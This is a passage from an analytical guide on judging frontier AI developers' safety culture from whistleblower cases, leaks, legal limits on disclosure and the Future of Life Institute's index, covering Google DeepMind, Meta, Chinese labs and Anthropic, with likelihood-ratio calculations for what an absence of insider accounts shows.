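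Legal limits on disclosure may also affect which objections become public. DeepMind's staff can criticise a Pentagon contract using facts from newspapers, but they can't describe a skipped safety test without revealing confidential information. Suppose they have ten serious objections to contracts and ten to testing, and each has a 30% chance of becoming public if it concerns a contract but only a 3% chance if it concerns testing. On average, we should expect to hear 3 objections to contracts and 0.3 to testing. Outsiders would then conclude that DeepMind's staff were concerned about military work but content with the tests.

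DeepMind may test its models well enough that few employees complain, and nothing in the public record rules that out. The Financial Times report is some evidence against it, because a lab that hesitates to publish unflattering results may also handle those results badly in private. Other evidence about DeepMind's safety practices has come from outside the company. For example, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) covers lawmakers' complaints about the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

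### Meta's treatment of critics

Sarah Wynn-Williams, Meta's best-known recent critic, never worked on its frontier models. She was a public policy director at Facebook and left in 2017, more than five years before Meta released its first Llama model. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*. Meta took her to arbitration, saying she had broken the non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left.

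The emergency order bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. It is temporary, was issued before a full hearing, and enforces a contract without deciding whether the book is true. At $50,000 a breach, ten critical interviews could cost her $500,000 if each counted as a separate breach. According to the Future of Life Institute, her lawyer said in 2026 that he couldn't promote the book either.

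The order is good evidence that Meta will spend money and accept bad publicity to enforce such an agreement. That matters to an AI researcher whose contract has the same term, but no public evidence shows how many of Meta's AI researchers are bound by it.

The National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to act together, also ruled against Meta, finding that earlier confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses in its agreements were illegally broad. The ruling helps ordinary employees more than senior ones, because US labour law generally does not protect managers and supervisors. Wynn-Williams was a director, and many of the people who know most about a frontier model run teams.

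Workers who leak risk their jobs. In February 2025 Meta confirmed to The Verge that it had fired about 20 employees for leaking confidential information, and said it expected to fire more. The firings could frighten someone who was considering giving a safety warning, but they aren't evidence that Meta punished anyone for one, since they followed leaks about company meetings and unannounced products.

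### What has come out of Meta's AI work

The most important leak about Meta's AI came six months after the firings. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules allowed the chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children a mistake and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

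The document is better evidence about safety culture than a transcript of a bad conversation would be. A transcript might show only that the chatbot's training had failed, but the document shows that people at Meta had considered the behaviour in advance and written that it was acceptable. Reuters reported that legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved the rules. The document doesn't show whether anyone objected, and it covers chatbot conversation rather than tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

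A few people from Meta's AI units have also spoken. Tijmen Blankevoort, who had worked on Llama, wrote an essay for colleagues as he left in July 2025. The press reported his description of a culture of fear and his comparison of Meta's problems to metastatic cancer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative headlined its item on him "Metastatic Misread?" and presented him as someone trying to fix Meta AI from within, which suggests the coverage sounded harsher than he intended. His complaints were mainly about layoffs, performance reviews and a lack of direction. These matter to safety only indirectly, in that people afraid for their jobs are less likely to deliver bad news.

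Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the published results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. LeCun had led Meta's research lab rather than the Llama 4 team, and he was starting his own company. But part of his claim has outside support. In April 2025 the ranking site LMArena complained that Meta should have made clear it was entering a customised version of the model.

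LeCun's remark may be the most useful insider account of Meta for comparing AI developers, because it is about how the people who built a frontier model reported their tests. But it only covers benchmark scores, which a company could exaggerate while testing honestly for danger.

Meta told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was developing an internal channel for staff to report breaches of its AI safety framework, anonymously if they preferred. The reports would go to the chief AI officer, among others, which could create a conflict of interest if a complaint was about that officer.

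### A rule for assigning evidence

The most useful way to sort these cases is by who made the decision that the evidence describes. The worker's job title shows whether he or she was in a position to know, but not whose conduct is at issue.

| Assign to | When | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI unit | People who build, test or release frontier models made the decision | DeepMind's delays in publishing research; Meta's Llama 4 test results |
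| Parent | People elsewhere made it, and it didn't change the models or the work on them | Woodall's redundancy at Google; the order against Wynn-Williams at Meta |
| Both | People from both took part, or a decision elsewhere changed the models or the work on them | Google's Pentagon contract; Meta's chatbot rules |

If nobody knows who made a decision, the entry should be "unknown". Evidence assigned to both the AI unit and its parent should count once in the company's total.

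Google's Pentagon contract concerns both the parent company and DeepMind. Google signed it, and the Cloud business sells the company's AI to governments. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Turner said that Google had accepted it couldn't veto uses and had committed to modify safety filters for the government. DeepMind builds Gemini, so its staff would probably have to make or approve such changes. Hassabis and his policy staff also received Turner's proposal before the signing. The failure to evaluate that proposal concerns DeepMind alone, though this conclusion depends heavily on Turner's account.

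Meta's chatbot rules count for both the parent company and its AI unit because lawyers and policy staff approved them alongside engineers. If it turned out that the lawyers had overruled the engineers' objections, the rules would still count for both, because they determined how the models behaved, but the case would reflect much better on the AI unit.

Evidence assigned to the parent company is still useful for estimating disclosure probability. The order against Wynn-Williams isn't a fault in how Meta builds AI, but it probably makes Meta's AI researchers less willing to talk, so it belongs in the estimate for Meta. DeepMind's lifetime clause likewise belongs in the estimate for DeepMind, regardless of who at Google wrote it.

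The rule also has to apply to companies without a parent. OpenAI's corporate and safety disputes appear under one name, while Google's appear under two, so removing only Google's corporate disputes would make a comparison unfair to OpenAI. The fight over OpenAI's restructuring was mostly about ownership and control, so a researcher should exclude it along with Google's antitrust cases, but keep Leike's complaint that his safety team lacked computing power.

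## Look for the Chinese developers' record in Chinese sources

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have very thin records in English. The Future of Life Institute lists no whistleblowing cases or leaks for DeepSeek or Z.ai, and only one case for Alibaba, from 2021, which is unrelated to AI.

DeepSeek's entry shouldn't be empty. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek engineers had handed in their passports, and The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* attributes the story to insiders. So people at DeepSeek had told a reporter something the company hadn't announced. The Institute may have left the story out because it isn't about safety, but it listed Project Skippy, which was about the privacy of xAI's staff.

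The Institute gives DeepSeek and Z.ai 0 out of 10 for their whistleblowing policies, and Alibaba 0.5. It gives a zero when it finds no information, so a company with no policy gets the same score as one whose policy only its staff can read. "Unknown" is therefore more accurate than zero for DeepSeek and Z.ai.

### Alibaba's 2021 case

In August 2021 an Alibaba employee surnamed Zhou publicly accused her manager and a client of sexually assaulting her. She had already complained internally without result. She protested in the company cafeteria with a banner, as DW reported, and her written account spread from Alibaba's intranet to Chinese social media. Alibaba fired the manager, and two senior managers resigned. Prosecutors decided not to pursue the fired manager because, according to Business Insider, they considered his conduct "forcible indecency but not a crime".

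Alibaba dismissed one person over the alleged assault, but it also dismissed ten employees who had shared Zhou's account. Liu and Huang (2021) reported in *Alibaba fires the staffers who leaked the sexual assault allegations* that the company said the ten had broken its rules on exposing content from internal forums. In November it fired Zhou for spreading false information. Fortune's *Alibaba fires the employee who accused her manager of sexual assault* (2021) called this a surprise, because the company had admitted bungling its first response to her. Li Yonghe, a vice president who had resigned over the scandal, then sued her for defamation.

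The case reflects on Alibaba as the parent company, since nobody who builds the Qwen models is known to have made these decisions. It is also five years old, and Alibaba has since changed its chief executive. But it gives a Qwen researcher good reason to hesitate before copying anything from an internal forum. Alibaba's code of ethics, filed with the US securities regulator in 2014, had already promised not to retaliate against people who report violations.

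### An anonymous account from Huawei

One of the most detailed insider accounts of a Chinese AI laboratory is about Huawei, which is outside the eight. Huawei makes phones, telecoms equipment and chips, and also trains a family of models called Pangu. On 6 July 2025, someone who claimed to work on the models published *盘古之殇* (roughly "The Sorrow of Pangu") on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

The writer accuses a rival team inside Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab of taking other companies' models, training them a little further and presenting them as Huawei's own. One supposedly improved Pangu model had 82 layers, compared with 107 in its predecessor, and its code still used the name Qwen. Another allegedly began as DeepSeek's V3 and loaded its files from a folder called "deepseekv3". The writer says that some colleagues wanted to report the first case to Huawei's internal compliance office, but that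 managers stopped them. According to the writer, more senior managers found out later and did nothing because the good results helped them too.

Huawei had denied copying the day before, after an analysis published under the name HonestAGI found that one released Pangu model closely resembled a Qwen model. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab replied that it had followed the relevant standards in using open-source code. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei’s AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025) described the lab as secretive and its public rebuttal as unusual. The denial doesn't cover the claims in the anonymous account, which had not yet appeared.

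The account is hard to assess because its author, afraid of being traced by Huawei's information security staff, attached no internal records. To prove they had worked there, the author described the lab's reorganisations and the free afternoon tea on working Saturdays, which once included crayfish. Some of the story comes from colleagues. The resemblance between the models is the easiest part to check, because Huawei and Alibaba both released theirs for download.

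The account doesn't mention AI safety, but two of its claims are relevant to safety culture. One is that managers blocked an internal report, and the other is that Huawei made most teams document where each model came from but let the favoured team ignore the rules. If that is true, Huawei also gave outside customers a model whose origins it had misdescribed, and they would have had trouble working out what weaknesses it had inherited.

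The author also explains why others kept quiet. Huawei employees who leave sometimes post a long farewell on the company's internal forum, and the author asked some departing colleagues whether they would use theirs to expose the relabelling. One refused, saying it would be a waste of time and might make life worse for those who stayed. The author feared for their family and posted regular notes to confirm that they were safe. In one note, the author wrote that Huawei was probably investigating and collecting names, but nothing in the later notes confirms this.

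The director of Noah's Ark Lab, whom the account accuses by name, resigned in March 2026. Digitimes reported that the resignation revived interest in the dispute, but that doesn't establish that the director resigned because of it.

### The departures from Qwen

Chinese business reporters learned much more about the inside of Alibaba's AI unit than English sources suggest. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Qwen, announced his resignation on X just after midnight on 4 March 2026. Yu Bowen, who ran post-training, left the same day. The head of Qwen's coding work had gone to Meta in January.

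LatePost, a Chinese technology publication, soon published an explanation from unnamed people close to the team, which Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* relays in English. Alibaba planned to split Qwen into separate groups for each stage of training, which would reduce Lin's authority. He had argued that all the stages should work closely together. Some executives also called Qwen 3.5, the latest model, a "half-finished product".

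Alibaba called an emergency meeting that afternoon, and later that day another Chinese outlet, 36Kr, reported what people had said there. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, an English version of 36Kr's report, describes staff questioning the group's chief executive, Eddie Wu, and other leaders. Liu Dayiheng, who led Qwen's reinforcement learning work, asked on behalf of several of them why start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud when Alibaba's own model builders were short of it. The cloud unit's technology chief blamed "several historical factors". The head of personnel admitted that the company had explained the restructuring badly.

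The complaints in the two reports were about computing power, hiring quotas and who would report to whom. Safety did not come up in either. Jan Leike's complaint at OpenAI was also partly about computing power, but his team needed it for safety research, while the Qwen staff needed it to build better models.

The meeting is some evidence of how Alibaba's AI unit handles bad news. A named team leader asked the chief executive hard questions in front of colleagues and got some answers and one admission of fault. That is a better response than Zhou got in 2021. But Alibaba badly needed to keep these people that week, and questions about resources don't threaten a product launch. We don't know how it would treat someone who wanted to delay a model because of a failed safety test.

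This counts as one episode. The four articles contain two sets of interviews, because Geopolitechs draws on both Chinese outlets and Cheng's article is a translation of a report from one of them.

### Posts on workplace forums

Zhou's accusation spread from her employer's forum, and the Huawei farewells also appear on an employer's forum. An employer can usually see who wrote a post there. Outsiders learn of the post only if someone copies it outside the forum, as the ten people Alibaba fired had done.

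Chinese workers also use Maimai, a professional network where people can post anonymously under their employer's name. These posts are weak evidence on their own, because readers can't tell whether the writer is an engineer, a salesman or a competitor. They're more useful for finding events that another source can confirm. A researcher could search for the Chinese names of DeepSeek (深度求索), Z.ai (智谱) and Qwen (通义千问) together with the words for resignation (离职), reporting wrongdoing (举报) and non-compete terms (竞业限制). Until somebody runs searches like these and saves the results, an empty entry for DeepSeek or Z.ai mostly reflects what is available in English.

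### Secrecy, defamation and non-compete terms

Chinese law gives workers good reason to be careful, especially with foreigners. Since March 2021, illegally supplying trade secrets to a foreign organisation has been a specific crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. The result of a failed safety test could qualify as a trade secret if it had commercial value and the company had taken steps to protect it. An engineer who gave it to The Washington Post could therefore face a heavier sentence than one who gave it to LatePost. State secrets law is stricter, but it covers only information the state has classified, and it is unclear how much of that private AI companies hold.

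Defamation can also be a crime in China, punishable by up to three years in prison, if the person making the accusation invented the facts. Under a 2013 court interpretation, an online post can count as serious once it has 5,000 views or 500 reposts, which any popular post about a famous company would reach within hours. Li's lawsuit against Zhou shows that an executive may sue. But none of the accounts from Huawei, Alibaba or DeepSeek mentions a prosecution, so the effect of the criminal law on AI workers is a reasonable guess.

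Employers can impose non-compete terms of up to two years on senior managers, senior technical staff and others who know secrets, if they pay compensation every month. Someone living on those payments would be unwise to criticise the company making them. People do still move between companies. According to a timeline published by Caixin Global (2026), Qwen's former technical head joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2024, and the Huawei author lists former colleagues at ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. These moves don't show how often DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba enforces such terms, since some of the people may have waited out a ban first.

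### Travel limits

The evidence for travel limits is better. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of some staff, including people in research and development, according to Firstpost's summary of The Information's report. The Decoder notes that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered the passports held.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported a wider policy that required people doing "advanced AI work" at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before going abroad. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, notes that outsiders did not know whether officials chose people by seniority or by role. By late September the authorities had told some of those affected that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's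 later report, stresses that this was not a blanket ban and might not apply to every family.

New national rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities stop citizens from leaving China who have broken technology export rules and might endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders would learn how far the rules reach only once officials had applied them.

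The travel limits are reportedly meant to keep technology and skilled people from going to the United States. Employees can still contact reporters without travelling, and the limits are publicly known because insiders described them. But a critic at DeepSeek can't count on being able to resign, move abroad and speak from there. When David Robinson criticised OpenAI in The Atlantic, he had no reason to worry about whether his family could still travel.

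Travel limits also can't fully explain the gap in coverage. DeepSeek began in 2023, and the first reports of confiscated passports came almost two years later, after its R1 model had made it famous. Hardly any reporters were asking about the company before R1. These reports don't name Z.ai, so its staff may or may not face the same restrictions.

### Censors, correspondents and translators

Reporters Without Borders ranked China 178th out of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025, but the controls are uneven. Censors left Zhou's accusation online in August 2021 but suppressed one that the tennis player Peng Shuai made that November against a former vice premier. LatePost and 36Kr could publish embarrassing details about one of China's biggest companies within a day. They might find it harder to do the same to DeepSeek, which Firstpost says the government regards as a "national treasure".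 This is a guess that should be checked against these outlets' coverage of DeepSeek's internal affairs.

Foreign newspapers have fewer reporters in China than they used to. In 2020 China expelled American correspondents of The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. This affects the counts, because Finke and Casper relied on the Times for much of their sample and had to add most of their Chinese stories by hand. Bloomberg and The Information have shown that foreign outlets can still find sources at these companies, but their stories so far have covered travel and investment, which interest their readers more than DeepSeek's testing procedures would.

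An English reader learns of a problem only if it becomes public in Chinese and someone translates it. If 20% of problems become public in Chinese and English-language outlets pick up a quarter of those, the English reader hears of 5%, and a colleague who reads Chinese would find four times as many. News of the Qwen departures reached English readers quickly because developers all over the world use the models. A dispute over a safety review at Z.ai would have a much smaller audience. The two articles the Institute cites for its Alibaba case come from The Guardian and DW, so its entry seems to depend on what the Western press had already reported.

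### Fewer people whose job is safety

Some Chinese developers may have few internal critics because, like xAI, they have few safety staff, but the evidence is thin. Cheng puts Qwen's core team at slightly more than 100 people, compared with nearly 2,000 at Seed, ByteDance's model-building division. Even if 5% of Qwen's core team worked on safety, that would be about five people. The Institute reports that Alibaba splits safety work between the Qwen team and the group's security department, so some of the people who see problems may not be AI researchers. The number of safety staff at DeepSeek and at Z.ai should be listed as unknown.

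The causes clearly don't apply equally to the three companies:

| | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported travel limits | Yes, since early 2025 | Unknown | Yes, since early 2026 |
| Insider accounts of its AI work | Travel limits | None found in English | Restructuring and resources at Qwen |
| Answered the Institute's 2026 questionnaire | No | Yes, except on whistleblowing | No |
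| Files reports for investors | No | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, for the whole group |

### Reports to regulators

Chinese companies must tell the government some things that American ones can keep private. China's rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to remove it, retrain or adjust the model if necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. Earlier rules on synthetic media require similar reports to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies must also pass a security assessment before offering many public chatbots. The regulator publishes the names of the services it has registered, but not the assessments.

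So a Chinese official may have a long list of DeepSeek's incidents while the public has none. That list would also have gaps. The Institute notes that the duty to report concerns unlawful content and isn't directly tied to catastrophic risks. In China, unlawful content includes a great deal of political speech, so a company could be excellent at catching forbidden remarks about the Communist Party and never test whether its model helps with bioweapons.

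News of an investigation occasionally gets out. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays a Gizmodo report that the regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, on suspicion of passing users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. The account is second-hand and describes only a suspicion. If the regulator published its findings, they would be better evidence about DeepSeek's internal conduct than anything now available in English.

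### Model papers

The papers that developers publish with their models are the easiest source to obtain, and many are in English. When Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the supplementary material included a safety assessment. In it, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate and said that an additional filtering system made its service considerably safer. The admission is useful because people who download the model don't automatically get the filter. The Institute also credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

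A paper can show which tests a company ran and whether it was willing to publish an unflattering result, but not which tests it skipped or whether anyone asked for more time. The safety reports that OpenAI and Google publish have the same limits, but outsiders can sometimes compare those reports with what former staff say.

Unusually, DeepSeek's papers on V3 and R1 mark the names of contributors who have since left the team. Anyone can count the marks and look for groups that several people have left, though the papers give no reasons for the departures. A reporter could start by contacting the people marked.

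### Stock-exchange filings

Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, as did MiniMax, a Shanghai developer of chatbots and video generators that isn't among the eight. Each had to publish a prospectus describing its business, finances, staff, major lawsuits and main risks. Directors can be liable if a prospectus misleads investors, so it is more reliable than a press release. Z.ai's prospectus is the obvious place to look for the headcount missing from English coverage, and its annual reports will show how that number changes.

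Filings reveal much less about safety culture. A warning that the company's models might produce harmful content shows that its lawyers have considered the danger, as nearly every AI company's lawyers will have. A staff table may show hundreds of people in research without showing how many test for dangerous abilities. As with SpaceX's reports, an engineer's objection to a launch would usually be too minor to appear.

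Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong, but its reports cover such a large shopping and cloud business that a dispute inside Qwen would hardly register in them. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, has no listed shares and publishes no such reports, so outsiders have to rely on its papers, its models and whatever its staff will tell reporters.

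## Decide what a lack of insider accounts shows

A researcher may search in both English and Chinese and still find almost nothing about how DeepSeek or Z.ai treats staff who raise safety concerns. That is some evidence of a good safety culture, because a company with fewer problems has fewer that could leak. The evidence is weaker if a problem would have been unlikely to become public.

### Put a number on silence

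A likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is under one explanation with how probable it is under another. Here the observation is a year without insider accounts, and the explanations are a good culture and a bad one.

Suppose a company with a good culture has 5 serious problems a year, one with a bad culture has 20, and each problem has a 30% chance of becoming public. The chance that all 5 stay hidden is 0.7^5, or about 17%. The chance that all 20 stay hidden is 0.7^20, or about 0.08%. A year in which no problems become public is therefore about 210 times likelier at the company with the good culture.

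At a disclosure probability of 3%, the good company has a silent year 86% of the time (0.97 to the power of 5) and the bad one 54% of the time (0.97 to the power of 20). Silence is only about 1.6 times as likely at the good company, so it does little to tell the two apart.

Multiplying the ratio by the odds you started with gives your updated odds. Someone who first thought the two cultures equally likely should be more than 99% sure of the good culture after a year without insider accounts at a disclosure rate of 30%, but only 61% sure at a rate of 3%.

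The 5 and the 20 are invented, and the answer depends on the difference between them. If the bad company had 10 problems instead of 20, the ratios would fall to about 6 and 1.2.

Many quiet companies have one or two accounts rather than none. The same method covers them, and the results change quickly:

| Accounts in the year | 30% disclosure | 15% disclosure | 3% disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Good culture 210 times likelier | Good culture 11 times likelier | Good culture 1.6 times likelier |
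| One | Good culture 53 times likelier | Good culture 2.9 times likelier | Bad culture 2.5 times likelier |
| Two | Good culture 11 times likelier | Bad culture 1.7 times likelier | Bad culture 12 times likelier |

At a leak rate of 30%, a single account in a year is reassuring, because the bad company should have produced about six. At 3%, a single account counts mildly against the company, because the good company would produce one only about every seven years. So two people who otherwise agree about a company can draw opposite conclusions from a single account if they disagree about its leak rate.

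### When problems don't surface independently

The same contracts, share plans and travel rules affect whether each problem at a company comes out, but multiplying 0.7 by itself assumes that the chances are independent.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody at a company will talk about anything, whatever its culture, and that otherwise each problem has the usual 30% chance of surfacing. A silent year then has a 25% chance under the good culture and a 10% chance under the bad one, so the ratio between them drops from 210 to 2.5. Even a small chance that nobody will talk matters this much because it would account for nearly every silent year at a bad company.

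Leaks also encourage more leaks, as happened at OpenAI. In the earlier example, each problem had a 5% chance of surfacing until the first one did and a 30% chance after that. The chance of complete silence depends only on the 5%, which gives a ratio of about 2.2. An observer who estimated the disclosure rate from OpenAI's record after 2023 and applied that 30% to a company that has never had a leak would overrate the company's silence as evidence by a factor of nearly 100.

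A bigger difficulty is that culture can change the disclosure probability. If managers at the bad company frighten people, its problems might surface only 3% of the time, while the good company's surface 30% of the time. The bad company would then be silent in 54% of years and the good one in 17%, so silence would be about three times as likely under the bad culture. With the other numbers unchanged, silence is evidence of a bad culture whenever the bad company's disclosure probability is below about 8.5%.

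A lack of insider accounts could also point to a good culture, since staff may have no reason to go to a reporter if their managers fix problems. If the good company's problems surface 3% of the time and the bad company's 30%, a silent year is more than 1,000 times more likely at the good company. Both explanations are plausible, and counting accounts can't show which is true of a given company.

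### How the Future of Life Institute treats missing evidence

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index has three indicators for whistleblowing, and two of them handle silence in opposite ways.

The track record indicator is closer to the second story, since it counts few leaks in a company's favour. It also requires that there be no credible retaliation cases in the past 24 months. On a literal reading, DeepSeek and Z.ai meet both parts of the standard because their entries are empty.

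The indicator for policy quality, which covers 29 items such as whether staff can report anonymously, counts missing information as 0. (The remaining indicator covers how much of a policy the public can read.) The policy scores have moved a good deal since the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 ratings, which also had 29 items:

| Company | 2025 | 2026 | Main basis for the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
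| Anthropic | 2.4 | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google | 1.5 | 5.6 | Its own survey answers |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 2.4 | 4.7 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | Survey answers from the previous edition |
| Alibaba | Not rated | 0.5 | Code of ethics |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | Nothing found |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | Nothing found |

Google told the Institute more about its protection for whistleblowers, and the Institute gave it credit for what it said. The protection itself is unlikely to have become almost four times as good in a year. The Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

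xAI's score fell by more than half. In 2025 it had 10 out of 10 for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety-related whistleblowing, and in 2026 it had 0 on the same item. The 2026 entry describes no change of policy that would explain this. xAI had stopped answering the questionnaire, and the Institute was working from older answers. The company may have weakened its protections, but a drop in disclosure or a stricter reading of the same answers would produce the same score.

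So the gap between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4 shouldn't decide anything, and neither should the gap between OpenAI's 5.4 and DeepSeek's 0.

The track-record indicator has no score of its own. Reviewers read the entries and give one grade for governance and accountability as a whole, weighting the entries as they choose, and the individual grades are confidential. DeepSeek and Z.ai both got an F, so their empty records evidently weren't enough to earn them a passing grade. But nobody outside the panel can tell whether a reviewer counted an empty record in a company's favor, against it, or not at all. Recording "unknown" on both indicators would be more consistent, because the same gap in the evidence could no longer count for a company on one indicator and against it on the other.

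### Silence about recent years is worth less

The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Six days later Devin Kim sued xAI over his dismissal, which Bloomberg dates to September 2025. When the index came out in July, its track-record entry for xAI listed only the Project Skippy leak. By then the most serious public allegation of retaliation at the company was a month old.

The Institute was not wrong to have a deadline, but a reader who took xAI's entry as a description of its conduct in 2025 would have missed a firing well inside the 24-month window. As of 3 June, xAI had no publicly known retaliation case in that window. An alleged case had become public by 9 June, although xAI's treatment of Kim had not changed in between.

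Because disclosure takes time, the chance that a problem is already public when someone looks is lower than the chance that it will ever become public. Suppose 30% of a company's problems from 2025 will eventually become public, but only a third of those have done so by the middle of 2026. The disclosure probability at that point is 10%, which lowers the likelihood ratio for silence from 210 to about 5. Some delays are much longer than Kim's nine months. Mira Murati's memo to Sam Altman took about four years to become public, and did so only because of a lawsuit.

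The Institute asks reviewers to give evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older cases, so that companies get credit for reform. The aim is sensible, but this weighting favors the years with the least complete record. A company that had only become better at hiding its problems could look like one that had reformed. One remedy is to return to each year's entry later and see how much has been added.

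### Anthropic's sparse record

Anthropic is the hardest case to interpret. Like the Chinese companies, it has few public complaints from insiders, but it also gets heavy press coverage and has the best-rated whistleblowing policy of the eight.

The Institute knew of no public whistleblowing or retaliation case at Anthropic between its summer 2025 edition and June 2026. In July 2024 the company publicly gave up using non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law that protects some AI workers who report catastrophic risks. The company's policy scored 10 out of 10 on each of the four items specific to AI safety, including protection for staff who report that the company has deceived outside evaluators.

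The policy is weak in two areas that matter particularly for the visibility gap. The Institute gave it 0 for protecting responsible disclosures to the media and 0 for providing a separate route for complaints about senior executives. In 2025, when its policy was still private, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it broadly protected staff who went to outside parties after internal channels failed. The question gave regulators and accredited journalists as examples of outside parties. Anthropic may have other internal rules that fit that answer, since the document it later published covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous capabilities. An employee who has read only the published document has little reason to think it protects staff who call a reporter.

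The record also isn't completely empty. Jacob Coxon's criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI was too general to count as a specific problem, but testimony from the Anthropic whistleblower due at the New York City Council's October hearing might count. It's worth checking because, in the table above, at a disclosure probability of 15%, having no accounts is 11 times more likely under a good culture, while having two is 1.7 times more likely under a bad one.

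There are at least four ways to explain why the record is so short.

Anthropic may simply have a better culture. If so, there should be a lot of disagreement inside the company and some sign that it changes decisions. Anthropic could show this by publishing how many internal reports it receives, what they concern and what it did about them. The Institute gave all eight companies 0 for measuring how well their reporting systems work, though it notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year. A company with a good record has an obvious reason to publish these numbers, so their absence is weak evidence against the better-culture explanation.

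Loyalty could also keep people quiet, though this is conjecture. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and someone who joined because they thought Anthropic was the more careful company might not want to create a scandal that helps its rivals. An anonymous staff survey would test this, because loyal employees who wouldn't talk to a newspaper might still tick a box saying that managers ignore them. If employees raised many more concerns in the survey than had appeared in the press, loyalty or fear would explain their silence better than contentment.

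Equity may explain some of the silence, because employees whose wealth depended on the November listing had good reason to avoid upsetting investors before it. Equity can't be the whole explanation, since some of OpenAI's staff spoke even though they also had equity to lose. If it does matter, accounts of events from 2024 to 2026 should begin to appear once people have sold their shares. A rise in such accounts in 2027 could also come from the extra reporters and lawsuits that the listing will attract. An account from someone who says they waited until they had sold would therefore be much more informative than the rise.

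Anthropic has also had less exposure, though not because it is small or obscure. Its headcount is probably close to OpenAI's, and it had slightly more than half as many stories in Finke and Casper's count. If press attention were the only difference, and it cut the disclosure probability from 30% to 15%, a year without disclosures would still be 11 times as likely under the good culture. But Anthropic has had no equivalent of OpenAI's board crisis, Musk's lawsuit or the restructuring, so its disclosure probability could be well below 15%. A lawsuit that opened its internal emails would be the best test, and if they revealed nothing damaging, the case for a better culture would be much stronger.

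More documents support a better culture than any of the other three readings, but they are mostly policies and promises. The small number of insider accounts adds a little support, and would add a lot only if someone could show that Anthropic's problems normally become public.

### What researchers have measured in other fields

The disclosure probabilities so far have been guesses because nobody has measured them for AI developers, but researchers have measured something similar in hospitals and listed companies.

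The rate of blood clots in patients' veins after surgery is a widely reported measure of a US hospital's quality. Bilimoria, Chung, Ju and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, suspected that hospitals that looked harder for clots scored worse. They used insurance claims for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 hospitals and sorted the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned for clots. The group that scanned least did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients, after adjustment for patients' risks, while the group that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots.

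Hospitals with more accreditations and other marks of quality gave patients preventive treatment slightly more often than the hospitals with the fewest (95.5% compared with 93.3%). They also recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8). A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate might well have avoided the better hospitals.

Doctors may scan more where patients are sicker in ways the adjustment missed, so extra scanning may not explain the whole difference. The busiest scanners also did about five times as many scans but found less than three times as many clots. If AI companies are similar, doubling the scrutiny of one company would less than double the number of problems outsiders find, so dividing that number by the amount of scrutiny would make the company look better than it is.

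The comparison with AI companies fails in three ways. Bilimoria and colleagues could count patients and scans, but nobody can count the safety decisions at DeepSeek or the reporters who tried to find out about them. Insiders can also be frightened into hiding what they know, which has no equivalent in scanning for clots. Finally, the hospitals chose how often to scan, so a high rate could reflect care on their part, whereas Elon Musk's lawyers read OpenAI's emails without OpenAI choosing that scrutiny.

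Accounting professors Kyle Welch and Stephen Stubben studied anonymised records of more than 2 million internal reports from over 1,000 listed US companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for employers. In *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (2020), Welch and Stubben write that companies whose workers made more reports had fewer lawsuits, smaller settlements and fewer fines. They argue that the number of reports reflects how willing people are to speak up more than how much goes wrong.

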